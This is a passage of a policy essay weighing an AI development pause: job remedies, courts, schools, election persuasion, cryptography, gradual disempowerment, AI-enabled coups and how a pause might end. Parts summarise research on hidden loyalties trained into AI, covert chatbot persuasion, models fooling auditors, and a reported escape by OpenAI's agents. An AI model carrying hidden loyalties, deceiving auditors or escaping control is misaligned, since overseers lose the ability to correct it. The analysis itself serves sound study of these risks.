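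Tax credits for keeping staff tend to waste money. A firm of 100 people that would otherwise dismiss five because of AI might dismiss only three if it got $5,000 for each worker it kept. The government would then be paying for 97 workers to save two jobs, at $242,500 each. The credit also seems badly aimed, since the American and French studies found that employers are cutting hiring more than they are dismissing people. A firm that keeps staff it doesn't need will have even fewer openings for young applicants. A credit for hiring and training beginners would fit the evidence better, though it would also subsidise some hires firms would have made anyway.

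Retraining has had mixed results in trials. In a large randomised evaluation of the main US federal programme, people with access to funding for training earned no more over the next 30 months than people who got only advice and help with finding a job. Programmes that screen applicants and train them for particular industries with employers' help have done much better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of such programmes and found earnings gains from about a tenth to more than a third. The best programmes are selective, so a government couldn't assume the same results for millions of displaced clerks. Retraining could also easily prepare people for work that AI will soon do.

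A shorter working week would let people take the gains from AI as free time. If AI raised output per hour by 15%, a 40-hour week could fall to just under 35 hours with no loss of pay or output, but nobody would have more money to spend. It is less certain that a shorter week would create jobs, and economists still disagree about whether France's 35-hour week did.

Public capital accounts give everyone a share of company profits, which is useful if income moves from wages to owners, but the accounts start small. If the US government invested 1% of GDP each year and earned 4% after inflation, each adult would have about $36,000 after 20 years, enough to pay out about $1,450 a year. To replace wages with such accounts, governments would need to begin long before wages fell, or contribute much more.

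Basic income would reach people whom the other remedies miss, including those who never find a first job. In a trial by the nonprofit OpenResearch, it reduced work modestly. The 1,000 low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than a group who received $50 a month. But a trial can't test how people would respond to the taxes a national scheme would need. The net cost of such a scheme would be below $3.2 trillion, because many people would pay extra tax roughly equal to what they received.

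### Whether to act now

The case for waiting is that nobody knows how many jobs AI has destroyed. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment. It adds that some firms blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons. Some economists also doubt that the largest remedy, a universal basic income, is a good one. Daron Acemoglu, who expects modest gains from AI, argued in 2019 that it was a bad idea, and preferred better unemployment benefits, retraining and support for low-paid workers.

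These objections are strong against starting a national basic income in 2027 but much weaker against wage insurance. Wage insurance would help people who lost their jobs for any reason, so officials would not have to decide whether AI or a recession was responsible. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* recommends adaptive policy because its scenarios differ so much. A legislature could, for instance, pass a larger scheme now that would start paying only if employment or workers' share of income fell below a stated level.

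Anthropic sorted remedies similarly in October 2025, suggesting training grants for almost any scenario, assistance for displaced workers if disruption were moderate, and public wealth funds with stakes in AI if disruption were fast. This is sensible, although a company that sells AI has an interest in convincing people that governments can manage the consequences.

### Which remedies need growth

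Amodei's plan for long-term support relies on tax revenue from fast growth, which a halt might prevent. If existing AI raised American output by 10–20% after a decade, the extra output would be worth $3.3 to $6.6 trillion a year at today's prices. A basic income of $1,000 a month would cost between half and nearly all of that extra output. In Korinek and Suh's model, growth reaches 18% a year under full automation. If the economy grew that fast without a halt, less than one year's growth could pay for the same basic income.

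Capital accounts depend on growth too. If rapid automation raised the return from 4% to 10%, the same contributions would produce about $70,000 per adult after 20 years and could pay out $7,000 a year. In Korinek and Suh's model, automation raises the return on capital while lowering wages, so the accounts would pay most when people most needed the money. Under a halt, the accounts would provide weaker insurance, but people would also be less likely to need it.

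Wage insurance and retraining need much less growth, but both need jobs for people to move into, so they suit a world with a halt better than one in which AI eventually does everything. If a million people a year claimed the $15,000 of wage insurance in the example, the program would cost $15 billion a year, less than 0.05% of GDP.

A halt would be hardest on workers if existing AI turned out to be only slightly cheaper than the people it replaced. Firms would replace workers, but output would hardly grow, so governments would have many people to support and little new income to tax. They could still afford wage insurance and training, but could pay for a basic income only by raising taxes sharply on people whose incomes had barely risen.

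## How public institutions would cope, and whether people would keep their influence

After a halt, courts, schools, election offices and security teams would still have to deal with the AI that people already use. Their main difficulty is that AI can produce a lawsuit, an essay, a political argument or an attack on a computer in minutes, while the people who have to check these things work about as fast as they ever did. In February 2023 the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld received five times its usual number of submissions, because AI had made stories easy to write, and stopped accepting any for a while (Shah and Levy, 2026, *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*), but courts can't simply stop taking cases.

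Another, slower danger is that governments and companies may have less reason to care what people want if AI makes them need people less.

### Courts and agencies

For two decades, about 11% of US federal civil cases involved someone without a lawyer, and the share hardly moved even during the 2008–09 recession. Shah and Levy found that it reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. There were 41,490 such cases that year, nearly twice the earlier average. Almost all the growth came from plaintiffs without lawyers, mostly in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing a clear complaint. The share barely changed in patent cases and other complex disputes.

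Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, some by lawyers and some not. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026.

AI is probably responsible for much of the increase in filings by people without lawyers, though none of this proves it. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts points out in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that consumer debt and defaults have also risen. But debt doesn't explain the AI-written text in the filings, and the last big recession caused no such increase.

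It is less clear how much the new plaintiffs gain. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found that self-represented plaintiffs' complaints with signs of AI drafting cited more law than those without, but that judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. Shah and Levy found little change in how self-represented cases end. The two results are compatible because, if about 14% of complaints are AI-drafted, as Cohen-Sasson estimates, a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher among them would raise the overall rate by only about one point.

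Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* interprets Shah and Levy's data more hopefully, as a hint that AI is helping people get to court. Settlements within six months rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Some of these plaintiffs presumably had good claims that they could never have afforded to bring without AI, though some defendants may have paid just to avoid the cost of replying.

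The courts have much more to read. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Cases don't yet take longer, but that could change quickly. Suppose a court that can close 105 cases a year used to receive 100. If filings rise by 14%, roughly the increase in all federal civil cases since before AI, it falls behind by nine cases a year, and after five years it has a backlog of about five months' work.

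Congress sets the number of federal judges, so courts can't handle more cases by hiring more judges. Some courts forbid AI in filings and others require people to certify that they have checked their documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*. These rules may reduce invented citations but won't reduce the number of cases much. Shah and Levy suggest letting judges use AI, though current guidance forbids using it to draft opinions. Another option they suggest is sending simple cases to magistrate judges or to a new lower court that would handle most of them with AI.

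It would be safer to use AI to sort cases than to reject them. If a program wrongly marked 2% of the self-represented cases from 2025 as hopeless, about 830 people would be denied a hearing unless a judge reviewed every rejection, and reviewing them all would bring back the bottleneck. A program that summarised filings and picked out cases ready for a quick hearing would do less harm when it was wrong.

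Government agencies have a similar problem. Shah and Levy warn that suing an agency has become cheaper while answering the suit has not. The gap is partly the government's choice, since its lawyers could use AI too. But a more efficient system would also attract more work. A judge who spoke to Thomson Reuters welcomed AI as a chance to widen access to justice, but warned that wider access would increase demand on courts.

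Freezing AI would do little to reduce filings, because existing models already write passable complaints and many people have yet to try them. But it would make planning easier, because a court that takes three years to change its procedures would be adapting to the same AI throughout.

### Schools

A teacher who spends five hours marking 30 essays may not be able to tell which ones students generated with AI in a minute. Schools can largely solve this by having students write under supervision. Using AI to help students learn is harder, and two randomised trials reported in 2026 had very different results.

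Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the better result, from a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Teachers in half the classes used Google's AI tutor in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. They introduced each topic, had students work with the tutor in pairs, and then led a class discussion. These classes improved by 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote and ran the exams. The true effect could plausibly range from almost nothing to twice the estimate.

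Stronger students gained the most. Google's figures imply that a student who started one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06, so a country that adopted the tutor could raise its average while widening the gap between stronger and weaker students.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where students used Khan Academy, an online learning site, and could ask its AI tutor for help. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what Khan Academy achieves without AI, probably because they seldom used the tutor. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a keen student, but most students don't use it that way. In a separate Stanford study, according to LA School Report, students were supposed to spend an hour a week with an AI tutor but averaged two minutes in one district and five in another.

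The countries, students and tutors all differed, so we can't attribute the gap between Sierra Leone and Tennessee entirely to the teachers. Still, the easiest conclusion to act on is that schools should give AI a set place in teacher-led lessons, because better models wouldn't do much for students who ignore them.

A freeze would help schools mainly by keeping the evidence current. Google replaced the model behind its tutor six weeks into the Sierra Leone trial. Without a freeze, a school that waits for a two-year study gets results for a product that no longer exists.

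### Elections

AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from the same mismatch of speed. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI moved people's views 4.6 percentage points further than debate champions did. The champions wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than champions who had practised against it.

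At full speed, AI made about 37 checkable claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, or one every 23 seconds, much faster than anyone could look them up. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and listeners could hardly tell them apart. But among people whom the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

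People had agreed to these conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a more worrying possibility, that a company could secretly instruct its chatbot to change its users' minds. The study's 3,160 participants used a specially built chatbot for ordinary tasks. With some of them, the chatbot argued against their opinion of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks this had moved support by about one percentage point, though the true effect could be anywhere from zero to nearly four. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

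The covert method failed mainly because people seldom talk to chatbots about politics. Although Velez and colleagues chose a topic with many openings for the argument and added news stories to create more, 40% of the targeted users never saw it. Users who saw it more often weren't noticeably more persuaded. The targeted users were also more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. A less restrained attempt would be easier to notice. In May 2025, people noticed when the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball.

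This is fairly reassuring about one chatbot and one issue over eight weeks, but less so about close elections. If 30% of voters used the same chatbot and it moved them by one point, the result would shift by 0.3 points, enough to decide a few races. To look for attempts to sway voters, auditors could ask chatbots the same political questions every week and publish any change in the answers.

Plain mistakes may be a bigger problem than manipulation. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports an October test of seven AI products on common questions about how to vote. In the test, 13.9% of the answers were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or out of date, as was one in ten of ChatGPT's. When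 the testers asked in Spanish, 32% of the questions got no usable answer, compared with 14% in English.

OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings when NPR reported them alongside its own test, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots did better at a harder task, debunking false stories about three-quarters of the time.

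The wrong deadlines are easy to fix, because election offices know the right ones and could publish them in a form that every chatbot can read. Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that election tools should ideally draw on a verified database, though he added that most voters wouldn't otherwise spend hours researching their options.

A freeze would do almost nothing about persuasion, since existing models are already more persuasive than the experts. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's written instructions, which a ban on training new models wouldn't restrict. If the law left two or three companies licensed to run chatbots, each would reach more voters, and any secret instructions it gave its chatbot would have a larger effect.

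### Computer security

On 5 December 2026, after telling the US government, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* does not name the algorithms or disclose the methods. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and said the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected.

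Cryptography relies on calculations that would take an attacker impossibly long, so a purely mathematical discovery that shortens them can matter more than a faster chip. Suppose breaking a code takes 2¹²⁸ steps. A computer doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about ten trillion years. If someone found a shortcut that took only 2⁶⁴ steps, the same computer would need 18 seconds. These numbers are only an illustration, since the size of the announced weaknesses is not public.

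One team can find a weakness in an encryption algorithm quickly, but everyone who uses the algorithm then has to replace it. Attackers can record encrypted messages now and read them later, once they can break the encryption. If a hospital must keep its records secret for 20 years and needs five years to switch to a new standard, it is already late unless a working attack is more than 25 years away. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027, but hospitals and local governments will probably take much longer.

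Defenders can make checking as fast as attacking by using proofs that a computer can check. Claude has written such proofs for 123 software libraries, so nobody has to read them line by line. These proofs used to take a great deal of work. The best-known example, for the core of the seL4 operating system, took 20 person-years. In some cases Claude found and repaired bugs before it could complete a proof.

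People still have to decide what to prove, and the results are narrow. One proof covers test programs built from a library for a particular family of chips, and it rules out memory errors only for inputs up to a certain size. A proof that software follows an algorithm correctly also doesn't protect anyone if the algorithm itself is weak, so defenders need new cryptographic standards as well as proofs.

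A freeze would probably help most with security. Suppose existing models can find 1,000 serious flaws in a country's software, and engineers repair 30% of the remaining ones each year. After five years, about 170 are left. But if a better model arrives every year and can find 300 more, the number stays at 1,000. A freeze would let the engineers catch up, as long as they also checked new software before using it. It would backfire if a secret project kept building models that are better at attacking while everyone else's defences stopped improving.

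### Gradual disempowerment

People might slowly lose control of the institutions that govern them even if AI helps courts clear their backlogs and engineers repair their software. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that this could happen without any AI turning against humanity, as firms and governments replace people one task at a time because AI is cheaper or better.

The argument starts from why governments and firms serve people at all. They do so partly because of laws and elections, and partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI supplied these instead, only the laws and elections would remain, and people would have less power to defend them.

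Workers have influence in the economy because they can quit or strike, and customers have it because they can take their money elsewhere. AI that does the work removes workers' influence, and if wages fall, it also weakens customers' influence. Firms could then start making fewer things for people with little money, without wishing anyone harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which people displaced from paid work can no longer afford basic necessities, even though the economy as a whole could be very rich.

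The state needs people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. 80,000 Hours argues that democracy could flourish after the Industrial Revolution because nations needed educated citizens to use the new technology and stay competitive. Income and payroll taxes still supply more than four-fifths of US federal revenue. If most revenue came from a few AI companies instead, a government would have to worry more about those companies moving abroad than about its citizens refusing to cooperate. Many oil-rich states already rely mainly on revenue that their citizens don't produce, and many of these states are dictatorships.

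People's influence over culture is harder to define. They have always decided which stories, beliefs and customs survive, by repeating some and forgetting others. If AI writes most of what people read and other AI chooses what to show them, ideas may spread because they hold attention, whether or not they do people any good. For instance, a company that measured its chatbot's success by hours of use would benefit if users had no friends and talked to the chatbot instead. Velez and colleagues found that deliberately steering opinion with a chatbot is difficult, but culture could drift in this way without anyone intending it.

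At present, people can use their influence in one area to protect it in another. Voters can regulate a company, and customers can boycott a newspaper that lies to them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that losses of influence in different areas would reinforce each other. Companies that earned most of the income could pay for lobbying and media, which would lead to laws favouring more automation.

So far this is mostly a prediction. Total employment has not fallen, governments still depend on taxes from workers, and AI companies are subject to laws that voters could tighten. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such stories and finds that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A halt would make that assumption false. People would keep the work that existing AI can't do, including most manual work and most soldiering, so they would keep some of their power to refuse.

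But the process Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require a breakthrough, and firms have only begun to use existing models. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers' share of income can fall steeply long before machines can do every task. A halt would therefore limit how much influence people could lose, without stopping the loss.

### Whether votes and shares would be enough

The most obvious objection is that voters can act while they still have leverage. Most of them think AI is moving too fast, and they don't need to wait for unemployment to rise. Pensioners are an encouraging example. They do little paid work and can't strike, yet governments spend a great deal on them, mainly because they vote.

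However, pensioners live in countries that still need everyone else to work, and those workers expect to retire one day. Nobody knows whether a state would treat people as well if it needed hardly any of them. Norway is perhaps a better comparison. It was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it put much of the oil money into a public fund. This suggests that countries should settle who controls AI and who benefits from it while governments still depend on their citizens. A halt could give them more time to do this, though they might not use it.

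People could also keep their influence by owning the machines. Public capital accounts, one of the remedies for lost wages, would give every adult a share of company profits, but that income would not by itself give people control over the companies. If a government agency held the shares and voted them for everyone, the agency would become very powerful. If people voted their own shares, most would probably ignore the ballot, as small shareholders do now. Under either arrangement, their ownership would depend on the state's willingness to enforce it.

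Together, the two objections make the outcome look much less inevitable, though neither defeats the argument. Votes protect property and property pays for political campaigns, so the areas of influence can also reinforce each other in people's favour. Kulveit and colleagues themselves don't think the loss of influence is unavoidable. They propose more research and data collection, regulation and international coordination to slow the growth of AI's influence and strengthen people's.

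### Seizing power with AI

Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone intending it. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a faster danger, that a head of state, a general or the leader of an AI company might deliberately use AI to take control of a country, even an established democracy.

Coups are hard partly because they take many people. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. Elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. The table shows the chance that everyone goes along with a plot if each person independently has a small chance of refusing or reporting it:

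| People the plot needs | Each has a 1% chance of refusing | Each has a 5% chance of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 60% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | Practically zero |

Real soldiers don't decide independently, because each watches the others, and a plot can survive some refusals. But the table shows why replacing a thousand people with AI and ten loyal engineers would matter so much.

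Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could increase the risk. Leaders could have an AI workforce loyal only to them. Somebody could train a hidden loyalty into a system that others use, so that an army's AI, for example, obeyed its manufacturer at the critical moment. Or a few people could have sole access to AI better than any expert at designing weapons, planning strategy or hacking.

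In *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, an interview with Wiblin (2025), Davidson discusses three kinds of takeover. Plotters could subvert an existing army, a private group could build its own armed force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power. The last would need no robots and might look legal for a long time. Even AI short of superintelligence could help with it, by doing the work of officials who would have resigned or leaked.

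AI could also make coups harder. If developers trained every military and government AI system to refuse illegal orders, and auditors could confirm that the training had worked, plotters would find these systems harder to corrupt than people. Nobody can yet confirm that, and an ordinary test would miss a hidden loyalty.

Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse inside AI companies, audits for secret loyalties, and stronger public oversight. They also want companies to share their best systems with several outside groups, and governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. If the AI from each of three suppliers had a 5% chance of carrying a secret loyalty, and a plot needed all three systems, the risk would fall to about one in 8,000, as long as nobody had corrupted them together.

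### Who controls the permitted systems

Davidson and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields like weapons design, so a halt would make the most dangerous of these coups harder. It could make others easier, because somebody would have to decide who may run the permitted models and their chips, and a leader who wanted to stay in office could use the powers needed to enforce the ban. Whoever had the best permitted system when the halt began could also keep that advantage for decades, whereas a company or government that gets ahead in an ordinary race may lose its lead within months.

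Preventing misuse also conflicts with preventing coups. Keeping a model that can design weapons away from terrorists means giving it to very few people, and those few could use it against everybody else. Governments could reduce the conflict by keeping the most dangerous abilities out of general use while letting many organisations run models without them. Legislatures, courts, opposition parties and newspapers could have models as capable as the executive's for everyday work such as reading budgets and checking official claims. They would need to do such work to keep watch on a leader who was gradually dismantling democracy.

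The limit on capabilities would also have to apply to the government that enforces it. If a halt exempted military and intelligence agencies, they would soon have better AI than every court, company and newspaper, and no competitor would be likely to catch up. In this respect, such a halt would probably be worse than no halt.

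## How a pause would end, and what earlier halts of technology show

Sanders (2026), in *Pause AI Development NOW*, quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in support of the Sanders-Casar bill on the day its sponsors announced it. The quotation described how OpenAI's agents had organised themselves during their July escape. Patel replied on X that pausing now would make an AI takeover more likely, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). He accepted that a pause might become important at some point, but wanted its supporters to explain what it was for.

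Supporters also have to explain how a pause would end, since it would achieve little if lifted too soon and would be a permanent ban if never lifted. Governments and scientists have halted several other technologies, with very different results.

### Patel's objection

Patel takes the danger seriously and expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). He objects to pausing now, but would support a pause just before AI begins to improve itself explosively, if people used it to make sure that the models about to do this were closely monitored, reliably aligned and able to align their successors. He warns that a global pause now would be hard to sustain, and that computing infrastructure would keep accumulating during it. This overhang could make the eventual jump in capability more sudden.

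In December he made a more specific proposal. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports Amodei's waiting period but would also let a company use a model to build its successor only after the public had been using that model for at least 90 days. He thinks this would help developers find and fix alignment problems, alert voters and governments to what AI can do, and stop the leading company from keeping its best models to itself.

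Some people think the best models will soon be too dangerous to release. Patel answers that a company that can't trust a model with the public certainly can't trust it to build the next one. This is a good argument against using such a model inside the company, but a weaker one for releasing it, because even a perfectly obedient model could help a member of the public make a weapon, and the company's own researchers are much less likely to try that.

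Patel's timing is hard to defend. In 2023 he suggested to Eliezer Yudkowsky that it might be better to wait for something like GPT-6 before drawing on the public's willingness to stop. GPT-6 now exists, and he would wait a little longer. The right moment may be obvious only in hindsight, and governments would need years to set up the inspections a worldwide pause depends on. But his question is fair, and supporters of a pause give different answers to it.

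### What people could do with the time

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, would use a pause to improve security. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he argues that labs should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence while AI was rapidly improving itself, and a lab that then noticed its models misbehaving could no longer slow down. Labs can improve security without more capable models, and outsiders can check it by trying to break in.

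Alignment research could also continue. *We're Not Ready*, a post whose author is married to Anthropic's president, argues that researchers still have a lot to learn from existing models. Critics reply that safety research depends on releasing new systems and seeing what goes wrong. A halt to training wouldn't stop people from using existing models, so researchers would keep finding faults for some time. But they couldn't study faults that appear only in more capable models. Patel's condition that models be able to align their successors might also require models better than today's.

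Some supporters of a pause want to replace today's methods altogether. *Comments on Manheim’s “What’s in a Pause?”* calls for far more time to build up the field of alignment and to develop kinds of AI that are easier to understand. This work needs no larger models, but it could conflict with a ban on research. The MIRI draft treaty would restrict work that makes general AI more capable, and a more transparent design that worked well would probably have that effect.

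Better tests are a separate goal from better alignment. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes the ability to develop AI safely from the ability to track how risky it is. Researchers can improve tests using existing models, for example by training a hidden flaw into one and seeing whether auditors find it. Auditors who miss a planted flaw in a weak model have little hope with a strong one, but even if they find it, a cleverer model might still fool them.

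Courts, schools and other institutions don't need better AI to adapt, and would mostly find it easier to adapt if AI stopped changing. Diplomats don't need it to negotiate either. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate a joint slowdown. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China.

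Better AI might nevertheless make a treaty more likely by frightening people. The subtitle of *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, quotes the claim that if we pause now, people still won't understand what is at stake. That may be true, but someone would have to build the more frightening model first. Kokotajlo and Erdil agree on an easier way to prepare, which is to stop antagonising China if a global treaty is likely to be necessary.

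### Making people cleverer

Yudkowsky and Soares would use part of a pause to enhance human intelligence. They think alignment may be too difficult for today's researchers, but that much cleverer people might solve it. This plan doesn't depend on more capable AI, but most versions would take a long time.

The version closest to practice is embryo selection. Parents using IVF create several embryos, a laboratory reads the embryos' DNA, and the parents choose the one with the highest genetic score for intelligence. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that this would add about 2.5 IQ points compared with an average embryo. If every family did it, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would rise from about one in 740 to one in 430. If better genetic prediction raised the gain to 15 points, the share would be one in 44.

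A child conceived in 2028 is unlikely to lead a research team before the 2050s, so the pause would have to last at least 25 years. Editing many genes in an embryo might produce larger gains, but dozens of countries prohibit using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. Enhancing adults, for example with brain implants, would be faster if it worked, but nobody has shown that an implant can make a healthy person substantially more intelligent.

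Cleverer people would also be better at building superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares are in effect betting that people clever enough to solve alignment would also be wise enough to solve it before building superintelligence. Making people cleverer is a reasonable project to fund during a long halt, but it is a poor reason to expect the halt to end soon.

### When to lift a pause

People have proposed four main ways to end a pause. Each could lift it too early or keep it in force forever:

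| Exit rule | How it could lift too early | How it could never lift |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Nobody has solved the problem by then | Legislators keep renewing it |
| Scientific consensus and public support | Experts with money at stake dominate the vote | A stubborn minority can block it |
| A regulator's approval | Companies or politicians put pressure on the regulator | Officials get more blame for accidents than for delay |
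| Measured risk ceiling | Assessors underestimate the risk | Nobody can prove that the risk is low enough |

Ending a pause on a fixed date is the easiest rule to check. It suits a task of roughly known length, such as locating chips or securing data centres, but it suits alignment badly because nobody knows how long that will take.

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence instead requires broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in. If 15% of experts believed that alignment was practically impossible, a rule requiring 90% agreement would never be met, while one requiring 80% could be. Public support could be just as hard to get. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 30% of respondents thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Unless some of them changed their minds, reaching 60% support would take six in seven of the others.

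A regulator can decide faster than a whole profession or electorate. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market in June 2026 and let them back after 20 days. Speed is useful if the regulator has good tests, but without them the decision is likely to depend on whom the regulator is more afraid of upsetting.

Under a risk ceiling, a lab can continue as long as the estimated danger stays below a limit. Gan describes the AI Futures Project's example, in which independent assessors hold each company to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month. That still allows a lot of risk, since a company at the ceiling would run an 11% risk over a year and a 45% risk over five. Assessors would also have to rely on judgement, because they can't measure the risk by counting past catastrophes the way an insurer counts car crashes.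 But they would at least have to state how much danger they are accepting.

*We're Not Ready* combines a ceiling with repeated pauses. Developers would resume once it was clear that they could advance by some amount with negligible risk of catastrophe, then stop again. This seems better than a single decision to lift the ban, because officials would never have to certify the whole advance to superintelligence at once. The plan still depends on good tests, and it would fail if a small step in training produced a large jump in ability.

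Other plans tie the end of a pause to what rivals do. Lifland would resume development, as slowly as possible without losing to China, if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that a single company could pause, move its researchers to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed. This partly answers the objection that stopping alone just gives rivals the lead. But Irving admits that the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, which companies seldom do. Its investors would presumably be quick to accept evidence that favored resuming.

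### Whether a pause would become permanent

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, worries that a pause could continue indefinitely. He once estimated a 10–50% chance that legal restrictions would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, with no predictable end date.

A halt could be hard to end because it would create inspectors, treaty officials and protected companies with something to lose when it ended. Scher and colleagues point out that people might back a halt because they fear unemployment, war or misuse, even if misalignment doesn't concern them. Their support would make a halt easier to start, but it would also make it harder to end, because a breakthrough in alignment would satisfy only some supporters. And as better algorithms made forbidden systems cheaper to train, governments would need more intrusive enforcement, which some critics fear could lead to permanent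 tyranny.

A pause might also end the investment boom that drives AI. In the forum post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that restarting would be difficult once the momentum was gone, and that AI would have to rely on the slow improvement of chips. Gan notes that the computing power used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, a thousandfold increase every five years. If the only gains came from chips doubling in performance every two years, the same increase would take 20 years.

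That delay is long but not permanent. Investors may also be less nervous than the post assumes. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of its 14-day waiting period and six-week training delay. A halt lasting years would be a much bigger shock.

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that a halt would last extremely long. She argues that if superintelligence would be so wonderful, people are unlikely to forget about it. She compares the worry to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put it out, in case you can never get warm again.

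Grace is probably right that a pause would not last forever. Future voters would know what they were missing, and would have at least as much right to decide as voters today. But Barnett's definition requires only an extra decade of delay, which is quite plausible, and a 50-year halt would be permanent for most people now alive. Governments have kept other technologies on hold for that long.

### Recombinant DNA

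In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Some feared that putting genes from tumour viruses into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, could spread cancer. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments until they had assessed the dangers. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

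Seven months later, about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter safety measures for experiments judged more dangerous, and that a few experiments should remain off limits. One measure was to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared harms failed to appear. By 1982, diabetics could use human insulin made by bacteria. No known outbreak of disease has come from the experiments that worried Berg.

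This is the most encouraging precedent for a conditional pause. The scientists had a specific question, a meeting at which to answer it, and a way to resume in stages. They could also develop the weakened bacteria without first doing the dangerous experiments. But the danger turned out to be smaller than they feared, so the episode doesn't show that a short pause can make a very dangerous technology safe. No one inspected laboratories either, and in the same years the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a secret organisation that went on to use genetic engineering to develop biological weapons.

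### Germany's nuclear power stations

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German government shut eight of the country's 17 reactors within months and set dates for closing the rest. The last three closed in April 2023.

Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power stations to estimate what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power. In their 2019 working paper, they estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and that the phase-out cost about $12 billion a year in total. In the version published in 2022, they put the cost at €3–8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. They concluded that the phase-out's benefits could exceed its costs only if people greatly overestimated the risk or cost of a nuclear accident.

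The phase-out supports Andreessen's point about hidden deaths, since nobody could tell which patients with lung disease would have lived if the reactors had stayed open. It also shows that a halt can hold for over a decade while doing more harm than good. The law did not provide for reconsidering the decision if the substitute proved worse, and the decision became harder to reverse as owners dismantled the reactors.

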